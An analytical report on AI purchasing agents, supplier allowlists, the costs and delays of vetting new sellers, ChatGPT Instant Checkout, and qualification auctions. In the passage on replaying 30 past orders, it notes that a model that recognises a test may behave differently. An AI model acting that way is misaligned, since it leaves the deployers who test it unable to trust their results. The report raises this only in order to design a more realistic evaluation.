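The computing cost supports Shahidi and colleagues. A simulated year, with thousands of messages, costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Both figures are small compared with the roughly $10,000 a year that a carton buyer could save, judging by the Danish and American purchasing records.

Vending-Bench 2 can't show what an allowlist would have cost these agents, because it doesn't compare open search with a restricted list. The scores also depend on how well an agent sets prices and restocks the machine. And the suppliers are simulated, so their tricks may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real fraudster.

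### What happened with real goods

Anthropic ran its office shops with Andon Labs, using real suppliers and real money. The shopkeeping agent lost money in the first phase, but by late in the second its loss-making weeks had largely stopped. By then it had a newer model, a web browser for comparing suppliers and a record of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also required it to check price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

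Anthropic counts the procedure among its most effective changes, but it made so many at once that nobody can tell how much each contributed. The result fits the case for making an agent that buys cartons wait for every quote. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would do if it could pay strangers, because a human had to approve each of the shop's purchases.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. Nobody could step in once trading had begun. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

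Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less on average, a saving of around 12% given an average price of about $20. That is twice the 6% saving that Carril and colleagues found when US military contracts drew about two more bids. The comparison is rough because a pallet of cartons has a nearly standard price, unlike a used folding bicycle, but the choice of agent may matter as much to the manufacturer as the number of sellers.

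People with the weaker agent didn't notice they were at a disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by the weaker model averaged 4.06 and those by the stronger model 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. A purchasing manager therefore can't judge an agent by whether its deals seem fair, and needs to compare its prices with other quotes.

All 69 traders in Project Deal were colleagues, so the market in effect had an allowlist. Anyone who cheated would have had to face the buyer at work, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The experiment shows that agents can find partners and agree on prices within a trusted group, but not what they would do among strangers.

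### Markets that only look deep

AI makes it cheaper to sell as well as to buy. A scammer with an agent can run dozens of storefronts and answer every request for a quote within seconds. This works particularly well against a buyer that favours the first reply.

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of getting a task done is falling much faster than the cost of checking the result, because checking still takes human time and experience. A market's apparent depth, the number of sellers making offers, can therefore grow faster than its verified depth, the number whose claims somebody can check. If AI adds thousands of sellers that nobody can check, a careful buyer has no more real choice than before.

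Suppose 40 unvetted carton makers send quotes in addition to the three vetted ones, so the market's verified depth is still three. With 43 sellers, the formula gives an average price of $81.82 and a yearly saving of about $36,000. If only five of the 40 can deliver, the average price is actually $88.89 and the saving about $22,000. If vetting costs $3,000 per seller, checking all 40 to find those five would cost $120,000, far more than the manufacturer could save in a year.

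How much this matters depends on whether AI can do the checking. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it cheaper to verify identities. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems can share blind spots. Both papers could be right about carton suppliers. An agent can look up a company's registration and accounts in minutes, but someone still has to stack a loaded pallet to see whether the bottom boxes collapse.

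*Grounded Scaling* (2026) goes further and claims that a market of AI agents cannot work without verifiable information about sellers' identity, abilities, stock, prices and results. It relies on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument that if buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they will pay only an average price. Sellers of good products then leave, average quality falls and buyers offer even less. Carton makers with strong boxes could leave an agent market for this reason. But "cannot" is too strong, since the Vending-Bench agents traded at a profit with unverified suppliers, partly because they could try a supplier and switch if it let them down.

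That kind of learning works best when a buyer orders often and a bad seller can't come back under a new name. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) argues that buying agents shift the difficulties of trade rather than remove them, since an agent still has to work out what a good is worth to its owner and how the seller arrived at the price. The paper's economic model predicts that buyers will adopt verification first in relationships with frequent or valuable trades. The carton manufacturer orders about once a week, so it can spread the expense of checking a new supplier over many orders. A firm that buys one forklift every six years can't do that, and a short list of known dealers may suit it better.

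### When a short list costs little

A short list of sellers costs little if the agent wouldn't compare more quotes anyway, if someone has already picked the best sellers, or if nobody can tell which unlisted sellers are real. The older agents in Microsoft's market often didn't compare more quotes, so a list of three good suppliers was close to ideal for them.

Restricting an agent to a list of vetted suppliers becomes expensive only when the agent both compares every quote and can recognise a bad seller. In the table of carton quotes, an agent that compares all eight sellers saves $5,556 a year. Losing one prepaid weekly order to fraud would reduce that saving by about $4,000, and losing a second would leave the manufacturer worse off than with its three vetted suppliers.

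The manufacturer could find out which kind of agent it has by running 30 past orders through it twice, first with quotes from the three vetted suppliers and then with quotes from all eight, plus one from a made-up dishonest seller. The quotes should arrive in random order and look like ordinary business, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. If the agent pays no less with eight sellers, vetting the other five isn't worthwhile yet. If it picks the dishonest seller, the manufacturer needs the allowlist to screen out sellers that the agent can't screen out itself.

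The answer can change with each new model. Andon Labs' trend line for the best Western models on Vending-Bench 2 rises by $822 a month, so an allowlist that cost almost nothing with a 2025 agent may be expensive now. But a newer model isn't always a better buyer, as Claude Opus 5.5 made about $2,000 less than Claude Opus 5. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the replay whenever it changes models, before it changes the list.

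## The time and expense of vetting a new supplier

Even if a test on past orders shows that the agent would pay less with more sellers to choose from, the manufacturer has to vet those sellers before it can save anything. Vetting usually takes weeks, much of it spent waiting for replies. For a buyer that spends little, it can also cost more than the new supplier would save.

### From first contact to first order

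Suppose the manufacturer wants to take on one of the five unvetted carton makers. It first looks the company up in a public register and finds out who owns it, which can take days if the owner holds it through a chain of holding companies. The manufacturer then checks the company and its owners against sanctions lists and collects a tax number or form.

Bank details need a separate check, because fraudsters often pose as a real supplier and ask the customer to pay into a new account. A careful buyer confirms the details by phoning the supplier on a number it found independently. The buyer also asks for an insurance certificate, which the supplier may have to get from its broker.

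Checking quality takes longer, because the carton maker has to send samples for testing. A security review should be short for a firm that only receives orders for boxes, but a software supplier with access to customer records might spend weeks answering questions. Lawyers on both sides then agree a contract. Finally, staff create the supplier's record in the purchasing system and, if the agent will order automatically, connect the two firms' systems.

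### Three days or six months

Published figures for how long onboarding takes vary widely, largely because they measure different things. *Average cycle time in days to set up a supplier*, from the benchmarking organisation APQC, gives a median of three days across 3,047 companies, but that covers only setting the supplier up in the purchasing system.

Graphite Connect's *The 2026 Procurement Benchmarking Report* gives an average of 18.8 days for the whole process across nearly 70 organisations, with a range from under three days to more than 91. Graphite Connect sells onboarding software, so it gains if buyers think the process is slow. A 2021 survey by HICX, another software company, found longer times. According to Stealth Agents, a staffing firm that compiled such figures, 63% of respondents took 15 to 28 days on average and 31% took 29 to 60. The largest companies tended to be slower.

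Zeiger (2021), in *The Monthly Metric*, an article for the Institute for Supply Management, reported that vetting a new supplier takes up to six months at many large companies and that there was no agreed benchmark. Six weeks for a carton maker is therefore somewhat slow but not extreme.

Finding the supplier also takes time. SAP (2025) reports that its customers take an average of 47.4 days to run a sourcing event, from setup to close, and that the fastest quarter take 17. An agent that collects quotes in minutes could remove much of that time. Vetting would then make up most of the remaining wait, so the deployer would notice the delay more.

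### Which steps AI shortens

The manufacturer's agent could search the company register, check the sanctions lists and read the draft contract on the day the documents arrive, but it would still have to wait for them. CAPS Research's *CAPS News* (2026) reports that delays are most common in supplier qualification and in risk and compliance review, usually because suppliers are slow or information is incomplete.

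iFactory's *Supplier Onboarding Automation with Vendor Management Digital Workflows* breaks a 32-day manual process into steps. Chasing documents takes 11 days, approvals take eight, compliance checks take five, and forms and system setup take four each. These figures are advertising, but they are useful for seeing how much faster checks could help. iFactory offers to cut the compliance checks from five days to 15 minutes. If nothing else changed, onboarding would still take 27 days. To reach the four days that iFactory advertises, suppliers would have to return their documents within a day and managers would have to give all their approvals within two.

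Buyers cause some of the delay themselves. According to Graphite Connect, one supplier in three complains of having to resend information, and an agent with access to the old records could avoid requesting it again. Managers can also review a supplier at the same time instead of one after another. Zeiger quotes Jim Fleming of the Institute for Supply Management, who thought a legal review lasting one or two weeks could often be finished in days.

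Graphite Connect also found that teams using AI for onboarding often took longer than teams without it. It blames duplicate and inconsistent supplier records, which AI doesn't fix. A simpler explanation may be that companies with slow, complicated onboarding are more likely to buy AI to help with it. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations, but it suggests that a deployer should time its own process before and after adding AI rather than assume an improvement.

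Faster vetting may also be less reliable. The teams that onboarded suppliers fastest tended to have less confidence in their supplier data. Finishing in three days is of little benefit if the process skips the phone call to check bank details.

### What the wait costs

While the manufacturer vets a new supplier, it keeps buying from the old ones at the old price. The cost of delay is the saving it misses:

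cost of delay = yearly saving × fraction of a year spent waiting

Under the auction formula, adding a fourth carton supplier saves $8,000 a year, so a six-week wait costs $8,000 × 6/52, or about $920. The table shows the same calculation for the published times.

| Length of wait | Cost of delay |
|---|---|
| 3 days (APQC's median, system setup only) | $66 |
| 18.8 days (Graphite Connect's average) | $412 |
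| 6 weeks (the carton example) | $923 |
| 6 months (Zeiger's figure for many large companies) | $4,000 |

The manufacturer pays this cost once per supplier. If it vets all five outsiders together, it loses about $2,600 of the full $22,000 saving during a six-week wait. The wait costs nothing if its current contract still has two months to run.

The formula works for goods a firm buys all year. For a single purchase, a delay can eliminate the entire saving. A firm that needs a forklift within two weeks can't buy from a dealer that will take six weeks to approve, however low its price. The agent on AWS Marketplace that wants one month of a login service could face the same problem. If vetting took Graphite Connect's average of 18.8 days, it would last more than half as long as the subscription.

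### How much spending justifies a check

Nobody seems to have published a good independent figure for the cost of onboarding a supplier. Veridion, which sells supplier data, claims that the manual process can cost up to $35,000 and the automated one $2,400 or less. The $35,000 figure can't be typical of carton makers.

A buyer can make its own estimate from the hours involved. Suppose vetting takes 20 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, plus $300 for company reports and testing samples. That is $1,500 for the first check. (The $3,000 a year assumed earlier would also have to cover repeat checks and the work of managing another supplier.) The check pays for itself within a year if the buyer spends at least this much on the goods:

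break-even spend = cost of vetting ÷ saving rate

A fourth supplier saves the manufacturer 4% of its $200,000 annual bill, or $8,000. At that rate, a buyer must spend $37,500 a year to recover the $1,500 cost of vetting within a year. A firm that buys $10,000 worth of cartons would save $400 a year and need almost four years to recover the cost. This is one reason small sellers with small customers often go unvetted.

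The threshold rises with each supplier added. The next table uses the saving rates from the carton formula, on the assumption that buyers of every size pay the same prices.

| Supplier added | Saving on the current bill | Break-even spend per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 4.0% | $37,500 |
| Fifth | 2.8% | $54,000 |
| Sixth | 2.0% | $73,500 |
| Seventh | 1.6% | $96,000 |
| Eighth | 1.2% | $121,500 |

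In the Danish tenders, each extra bid lowered the price by about 2.5%, which gives a threshold of $60,000. Using Veridion's figure of $35,000 for vetting would raise the threshold for a fourth supplier to $875,000. A purchasing manager should therefore find out what vetting costs at their own firm before arguing about the saving rate.

If the year starts when the vetting does, a six-week wait leaves 46 weeks of savings and raises the break-even spend from $37,500 to about $42,400. If the manufacturer kept the supplier for three years, with a $500 re-check in each of the second and third years, it would spend $2,500 on vetting, and the break-even spend would fall to about $20,800 a year.

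### When an approved supplier fails

A short list of vetted suppliers costs more when one of them can no longer deliver. In October 2025, a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese authorities disrupted supplies from Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. One car parts maker described the chips as technically easy to replace. Another, Valeo, had found alternatives for 95% of the volume it bought from Nexperia each year, according to Malay Mail (2025), but its customers had not yet approved them.

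According to European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*, the European carmakers' association expected chip stocks to last "only a few weeks", while approving new suppliers and building up production would take "several months". Approval was only part of that delay, since other chipmakers also needed time to add capacity. S&P Global explained that parts makers with a second source in place could activate it, while the others had to start looking for one.

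Having three vetted suppliers gives the carton manufacturer some protection. If one fails, the average price rises from $100 to $106.67 a pallet under the auction formula. Over the six weeks needed to approve a replacement, the manufacturer would buy 240 pallets and pay about $1,600 extra, provided that the two remaining suppliers can make enough boxes.

With only one approved supplier, the loss could be much larger:

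expected yearly loss = chance of failure in a year × weeks without supply × loss per week

Suppose the manufacturer has two weeks of cartons in stock and loses $20,000 in profit for every week it can't ship its goods. A six-week approval would leave it without cartons for four weeks and lose it $80,000. Even if the supplier fails only once in 40 years on average, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, which is more than the $1,500 cost of vetting a second supplier in advance. A backup can therefore be worth approving even if it never offers the lowest price. The backup should buy its paper from a different mill, because a shortage at a shared mill could stop both suppliers.

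The manufacturer could also wait for a failure and then rush the vetting, but Zeiger describes this as a fraud risk. Companies hurried to approve new suppliers during the pandemic, and researchers at the consultancy Deloitte listed that haste among the causes of fraud.

### ChatGPT's Instant Checkout

Platforms have to onboard sellers too. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy things without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that shoppers could buy from American Etsy sellers immediately, and listed over a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, as "coming soon". ChatGPT could show products from across the web, but it could complete a purchase only if the merchant had applied and connected its systems.

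In November, OpenAI released a shopping tool that searched all public websites, but without Instant Checkout. Jones (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches shopping assistant* that OpenAI left the feature out because it would have worked only for certain stores, and the company didn't want to limit where people could buy. A spokesperson explained that without a connection to a shop, the model would have to guess how to use the shop's checkout.

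In early February 2026, Shopify said that closer to 30 of its merchants were live, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that on 3 March Shopify's president put the number at around a dozen, including merchants selling through Google's and Microsoft's AI tools as well as ChatGPT. The same day, Shopify's finance chief promised that thousands more would be live within weeks, according to Newsquawk's *Shopify (SHOP) CFO says thousands more merchants will be live* (2026). The next day, news broke that OpenAI was dropping Instant Checkout.

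Slow onboarding held down the number of sellers. OpenAI advertised that a merchant already using Stripe could turn on agent payments with as little as one line of code. But it had to onboard each retailer individually, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*, which relays reporting by The Information. Shopify's president blamed the AI companies for the delay, though Shopify had its own reasons to blame someone else.

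This doesn't explain the poor sales at the retailers that did connect. Etsy had millions of items on Instant Checkout from the start and still saw few sales, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Walmart offered about 200,000 products from November, as Search Engine Land's *Walmart* reports, and shoppers were a third as likely to buy inside the chat as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. Forrester found that American shoppers' use of Instant Checkout stayed low and flat from launch to end. If a shortage of sellers had been the main obstacle, use should have grown when Walmart joined.

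Shoppers may never have formed the habit because so few products had the button. But the button also worked badly for ordinary shopping. At launch it handled one item at a time, and a Walmart executive said customers feared getting five boxes when they wanted everything in one. Retailers also wanted coupons, loyalty points and live stock levels. Walmart later put its own shopping assistant inside ChatGPT, with a basket and customer accounts. In a pilot, its users bought at roughly 70% of the rate of people on Walmart's website, according to a report that Forrester cites. The two comparisons may not use the same baseline, but they suggest that the checkout's design hurt sales more than the chat did.

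The effect of the missing tax system is harder to judge. The Decoder reported that, as of February, OpenAI had no way to collect and pay state sales taxes. That could have kept merchants from joining or made OpenAI reluctant to add them. It does little to explain shoppers' behaviour, since few people abandon a purchase over how the sales tax reaches the state.

Retailers had another reason to leave Instant Checkout. Mishra (2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* that Etsy told CNBC Instant Checkout mainly let it see a transaction after the purchase, while its own app could provide data on shoppers earlier. Some sellers may therefore have stayed out, or left, even if connecting had been free and instant.

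Weak demand and a clumsy checkout probably mattered more than onboarding at the large retailers, but onboarding mattered more for the Shopify merchants who never got in. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a vaguer reason, that the first version lacked flexibility. After that, merchants could use their own checkouts, and ChatGPT could show Shopify merchants' products without extra work by each merchant. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began rolling out in November 2026, also works with existing checkouts. However, Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) warns that some sites may block its purchases by accident.

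## Small sellers without a verified identity

Vetting a carton maker costs about the same whether the manufacturer will buy $5,000 or $5 million worth of boxes from it each year. At the $1,500 assumed earlier, the check costs 30% of the first year's spending with the small supplier and 0.03% with the large one. A large supplier may deserve a closer look, but even Veridion's figure of $35,000 would be 0.7% of $5 million. If the manufacturer makes every seller pass the same check, most of the sellers it excludes will be small.

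Getting approved also costs the seller money. Suppose a two-person workshop spends ten hours, at $60 an hour, finding documents, preparing samples and answering questions. If it keeps 10% of its sales as profit, a customer that spends $5,000 a year brings it $500 a year, less than the $600 it spent getting approved. Many such workshops won't apply, and the manufacturer will never know that it excluded them.

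### No record without a first sale

A careful buyer wants to hear from a seller's earlier customers, and a new seller has none. It can't build a record until somebody buys from it, but buyers with allowlists won't buy from it until it has a record. Designers of online markets call this the cold-start problem.

Each buyer's caution can make sense even when buyers as a group would gain from trying the newcomer. Suppose twenty small firms each buy 40 pallets of cartons a year at $100. A new carton maker offers them at $96, paid in advance. Of every twenty new makers, 19 deliver and one keeps the money. The first firm to try the newcomer can expect:

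0.95 × $160 saved − 0.05 × $3,840 lost = −$40

Each of the 20 firms would rather let another go first. But if one took the chance, received its cartons and published the result, the other 19 could save up to $3,040 a year between them.

The new seller can break the deadlock with a discount. If it charges less than $95 a pallet on the first order, the first buyer comes out ahead on average, and a maker with costs of $90 can still earn a profit. An allowlist prevents this because it blocks the order at any price.

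Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, makes a similar argument about workers. An employer that hires someone without experience produces information about their ability. If that information is public, the worker gets the benefit, so firms will hire too few newcomers unless workers can compensate their first employer.

Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave each one a public evaluation, either detailed or coarse. Being hired and receiving a detailed evaluation each substantially improved workers' later employment. Because selection was random, the improvement from being hired can't simply reflect better workers getting hired first. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the whole market exceeded the cost of the experiment.

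A trial order from the manufacturer would probably help a new carton maker in the same way, especially if the manufacturer published details such as how late the pallets came and how much weight the boxes held. But the manufacturer has little reason to tell its competitors about a cheap supplier. A seller's record is also easier to abuse than a worker's, because a carton maker can deliver ten small orders perfectly and then disappear with the prepayment for a large one.

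### What an agent can check about a stranger

A company's entry in a public register shows only that it legally exists. The UK register includes companies whether or not they go on to trade, according to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026). Most UK businesses aren't companies. The government's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2024* (2024) counts 5.5 million private businesses at the start of 2024, of which about 2.9 million were sole proprietors with no employees. About 2.1 million were trading companies, according to ByteStart's *How many small businesses and limited companies are there in the UK?* (2025).

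The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that works across borders and links to a public record of an organisation's official name, registered address and any parent company. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts 3.1 million active codes worldwide at the end of June 2026. That is fewer than the 5.7 million private businesses in the UK alone counted in *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025).

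About 335,000 of the codes belong to US organisations. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) counts 36.2 million small businesses in the country, 29.8 million of them without employees, and 21,041 large ones.

| Proof of identity | Holders | Businesses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK company registration (trading companies, 2024) | 2.1 million | 5.5 million | 38% |
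| LEI, all US businesses | 335,000 | 36.2 million | 0.9% |
| LEI, US businesses with employees | at most 335,000 | 6.4 million | 5% at most |

The American shares are approximate because the business counts are older than the LEI count. They are also too high, since some of the codes belong to investment funds, which don't sell anything a purchasing agent would buy. Firms often get a code because a regulator requires it, but a small carton maker usually faces no such requirement. GLEIF gives these requirements as the main reason for recent growth in India, Latvia and Lithuania.

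An LEI can also be out of date. Holders are supposed to renew it every year, which prompts a new check of the record, but only 62% of codes were in good standing at the end of June. The renewal rate was 89.8% in Japan and 2.2% in China. An agent that rejected lapsed codes would turn away nearly every Chinese carton maker with an LEI, including sound companies that saw no point in renewing.

A newer digital version, the verifiable LEI or vLEI, lets software confirm a firm's identity from a cryptographically signed credential. A firm applies to an approved issuer, which gives it one credential for the company and others for people in official roles, according to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*. Each issuer sets its own fees. Six issuers joined in 2025, according to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*, and others have qualified since. There seems to be no public count of firms with a vLEI, but it can't exceed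 the number with an LEI, because a firm needs an LEI first.

The main attraction for small sellers is that they could prove their identity once and show the result to every buyer. GLEIF and the Bank for International Settlements have tested a prototype that connects financial networks in several countries, including the UK and Brazil. According to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*, the prototype addresses repeated manual checks and duplicate documents, which particularly burden small and medium-sized firms.

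The saving would be modest for cartons. If confirming a seller's identity takes four of the 20 hours the manufacturer spends on vetting, a credential would save $240 of the $1,500 and lower the break-even spend for a fourth supplier from $37,500 to $31,500. Someone would still have to check that the seller is solvent and that its boxes hold the stated weight.

### Which shops an agent can see

Sales platforms reach far more small sellers than the LEI does, partly because many sellers don't have to apply. Two open standards let agents buy from online shops: the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google and Shopify released in January 2026. In a guide for merchants with sales under roughly $10 million, Search Engine Journal advises most of them not to read either standard, because their platform makes the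 connection for them. The amount of work left for the seller depends on the platform.

| How the merchant sells | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Shopify, if eligible and in the US | Nothing, since the feature is on by default |
| PayPal | Often nothing, since PayPal enrols millions of merchants automatically |
| BigCommerce, Wix or Squarespace | Switch on an integration run by Stripe |
| WooCommerce | Install a plugin, usually in an afternoon, and keep it updated |
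| Its own site, with Stripe | Add as little as one line of code |
| Its own site, with neither Stripe nor PayPal | Change platform, add one of them or build the connection itself |

Shopify sends the catalogues of eligible merchants to ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, so a shop owner who has never heard of AI agents can be visible in all four. An owner who sells the same goods at the same price through a home-made website may be missing from all of them. This difference does not reflect how honest either shop is, and the independent owner may never find out why orders are going elsewhere.

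Being connected isn't always enough, because agents also need clear product data. The guide reports a test of a personal website against seven rules from Google for making sites friendly to agents. The site failed one because a default setting in its design software had removed the cursor change on buttons, so the agent couldn't tell what it could click. A carton maker without a web developer would be unlikely to find such a fault.

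Default enrolment helps the manufacturer less than the table suggests. These systems suit shops with a catalogue and fixed prices, but a carton maker often prices each order by email. Being visible to the agent also doesn't put a seller on the manufacturer's allowlist.

### Exporters cut off by the cost of compliance

International banking offers evidence of what happens to small firms when checking them, or the banks they use, costs more than their business is worth. A local bank in Croatia, for example, often needs a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent, to send and receive payments abroad and help make sure exporters get paid. In June 2014, US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas a record $8.9 billion for violating sanctions. Banks faced higher compliance costs and a greater risk of fines, and many cut off local banks that no longer seemed worth serving.

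In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) asked 91 local banks in 28 economies why other banks had ended relationships with them. The most common answer, at 37%, was that the business was too small to justify the cost of the extra checks. Only 3% blamed weaker demand from their own customers. The local banks were describing other banks' motives, but their answers fit the timing of the terminations.

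The researchers then studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. They matched exporters in towns where a bank had lost a correspondent bank to similar exporters, in the same industry and country, in towns where no bank had. The sample had 23,751 firms. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, gives the results of a later version that instead links each exporter to its own main bank.

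| Effect of losing a correspondent | Comparison by town (2023) | Comparison by main bank (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exporting, at first | 3.8 points lower | 5.2 points lower |
| Chance of exporting, after four years | 35.2 points lower | 19.8 points lower |
| Export revenue | 53% lower after two years | 57% lower after four years |

The four-year figures differ so much that the size of the long-run effect is uncertain. Data on main banks mostly cover larger firms, which may cope better. But both versions show serious damage that grows with time. In the comparison by town, affected exporters also had 11.8% fewer employees after four years than similar firms elsewhere. *Broken Relationships*, the final version of the study by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that small and medium-sized firms suffered especially and that some firms closed.

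These firms were probably not weaker to begin with. The main method showed no sign that exporters in the two groups of towns were following different trends before the banks withdrew, although a second method showed small differences.

Other exporters in the same country did not simply take over the lost trade. As more of an industry lost access, even firms in unaffected towns became slightly less likely to export. Borchert and colleagues suggest that some foreign buyers may have moved all their orders to another country. In the carton example, the vetted supplier gains most of what the others lose, but if buyers find a whole region too much trouble, all its sellers can lose business.

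One manufacturer's allowlist does much less harm than the loss of a correspondent bank. Correspondent banking is highly concentrated, with five banks holding 92% of US trade finance claims, so a local bank that lost its correspondent struggled to find another. A carton maker turned away by one manufacturer can sell to another. The harms would be more similar if thousands of deployers relied on the same two or three platforms' lists, because a seller could then lose most of its customers through a single refusal.

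Sellers that can't get a bank account can also lose buyers as a result. Vixio reports that Finnish banks rejected around 11% of account applications from companies and other legal entities in 2024, though not always because of money-laundering rules. A carton maker that can't open a business account will fail the manufacturer's check on bank details, even if its boxes are good.

### What the buyer loses, and what it costs everyone else

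The price formula captures only part of the manufacturer's own loss, because it assumes that every seller offers the same cartons. If the manufacturer ships glass lamps, a two-person workshop might make a padded insert that nobody else sells. The inserts would cost $5,000 a year and prevent $8,000 worth of breakages. That $5,000 is far below the break-even spend for a supplier that only offers a lower price, but the inserts would save a net $3,000 a year and repay the $1,500 check in six months. A purchasing manager should therefore ask the people who pack the lamps, as well as the people who compare prices, what they would buy from a small seller.

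Turning small sellers away also keeps the manufacturer dependent on its three approved suppliers. A workshop that makes 200 pallets a year can't replace any of them now. If enough buyers order from it, it may be large enough to do so in five years, and the three suppliers would then have to consider it when they set prices. Every other carton buyer in the area would share that benefit, so the manufacturer has only a weak incentive to help the workshop grow.

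Sellers and later buyers bear the rest of the loss. The workshop loses the profit on orders it never gets, and other buyers go without the information that a first order would have given them. In the example of the twenty firms, a trade association could solve the problem by paying one member slightly more than $40 to place the first order.

### When a missing identity is a warning

Some sellers lack a verified identity because they couldn't get one. A fraudster whose last shop took customers' money and delivered nothing will not want to register the next one under the same name, and a firm under sanctions may hide its owners. Others are unverified because checks are expensive or because the law exempts small sellers from them. A buyer should worry more about an unverified seller when an honest one could easily have been verified.

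Suppose 95 of 100 carton makers are honest and the other five are frauds that can't pass an identity check. If verification is slow and expensive, perhaps only 40 of the honest makers have it. The unverified group then contains 55 honest makers and five frauds, so about 8% of it is fraudulent. If verification becomes cheap enough for 90 honest makers, the unverified group shrinks to five honest makers and five frauds, so half of it is fraudulent. An allowlist of verified sellers would exclude 55 honest makers in the first case and five in the second. A strict rule is much easier to defend once verification is cheap, but the five honest makers still unverified will find it harder than before to persuade anyone to trust them.

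Platforms can verify sellers cheaply because they already have much of the information and can spread the cost across many buyers. A payment company that has served a shop for three years knows who collects the money and how often customers demand it back. If a platform spends $1,500 checking a carton maker and 300 buyers rely on the result, the check costs $5 per buyer.

Some evidence suggests that this sort of vouching helps the people buyers know least about. *Does Information Help or Hinder Job Applicants from Less Developed Countries* finds that verified work experience in an online labour market gave applicants from less developed countries an extra advantage in outcomes such as getting interviews and being shortlisted. The effect was stronger with experienced employers, which suggests that employers had to learn what the information meant. A purchasing agent may also need help interpreting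 it, so its deployer should specify what a platform's badge covers, since a badge can confirm a seller's identity without anyone having tested the goods.

A platform that earns fees from its sellers also has a reason to be lenient with them. A seller whose good record exists only on one platform can't easily leave. GLEIF warns against this lock-in and argues that the economics of verification deserve as much attention as its legal and technical design. GLEIF runs the LEI system, so it has an interest in the alternative, but a small carton maker would be better off with a record it could take to any buyer.

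The manufacturer can have its agent record the reason for each refusal to find out how many small sellers it is losing. A basic allowlist refuses both a carton maker that failed a sanctions check and one that nobody has checked, without distinguishing between them. If 50 sellers approach the agent in a year and 45 are refused because nobody has checked them, the manufacturer knows very little about whether its list is keeping out bad sellers.

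## Vetting sellers before or after they quote

The carton manufacturer can let its agent take quotes from any seller but pay only those that pass vetting. These quotes can win orders, unlike shadow quotes, so sellers have a reason to make them realistic. Because no money goes to unvetted sellers, this is the least risky way to get more competition. The remaining risks are wasted checks, delay and messages that mislead the agent.

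Companies vet sellers either before they bid (pre-qualification) or only after the bids are in (post-qualification). *When Does It Pay to Delay Supplier Qualification?* (Wan, Beil and Katok, 2012) mentions that the engineering firm Bechtel has vetted first, while a pharmaceutical company buying industrial chemicals took bids from sellers it hadn't yet vetted. Many drug companies still vet first because they worry about quality, according to *The Source of the Problem* (Walker, 2021).

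### The two procedures

Zhang, Chen and Katok (2021), in *Now or Later?*, set out both procedures for a buyer with one vetted supplier and several unvetted ones, called entrants. Pre-qualification works like this:

1. The buyer decides how many entrants to vet and vets them all at once.
2. Those that pass join the vetted supplier in a descending auction, which starts at the current contract price.
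3. The last seller left wins, at the price where its final rival quit. If no entrant passes, the vetted supplier keeps the contract at the old price.

Post-qualification reverses the order:

1. Every seller joins the auction, vetted or not.
2. When the vetted supplier drops out, the price immediately falls by a fixed amount to allow for the cost of checking an entrant. The entrants then carry on until one is left.
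3. The buyer vets the lowest bidder. If it fails, the buyer vets the next lowest, and so on until one passes. If every entrant that outlasted the vetted supplier fails, the vetted supplier gets the contract at the price where it dropped out.

The fixed amount in step 2 is the cost of a check divided by the chance of passing. If a check costs the manufacturer $1,500 and 80% of carton makers pass, the amount is $1,875, or $0.94 a pallet on a year's order of 2,000. An entrant that is $0.94 a pallet cheaper saves the manufacturer $1,875 if it passes. The expected saving is 80% of that, or $1,500, which only covers the check, so a smaller price gap isn't worth investigating. Because the manufacturer expects to gain by checking any entrant that beats this margin, sellers don't have to rely on a promise that it will.

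The agent can collect sealed quotes until a deadline instead of running a live auction, and then vet sellers starting with the cheapest. Wan and colleagues note that their main results also hold for sealed bids.

A buyer can also do some checks before the auction and the rest afterwards. *RFQ Auctions with Supplier Qualification Screening* (Wan and Beil, 2009) finds that delaying checks raises the expected contract price, because the buyer has to discard low bids from sellers that turn out to be unqualified. A careful mix can still beat the usual practice of vetting first, particularly when vetting is moderately expensive compared with the value of the contract. The manufacturer could look up each seller's registration and screen it for sanctions before accepting a quote, then test boxes only from the cheapest seller.

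### Why sellers bid less keenly
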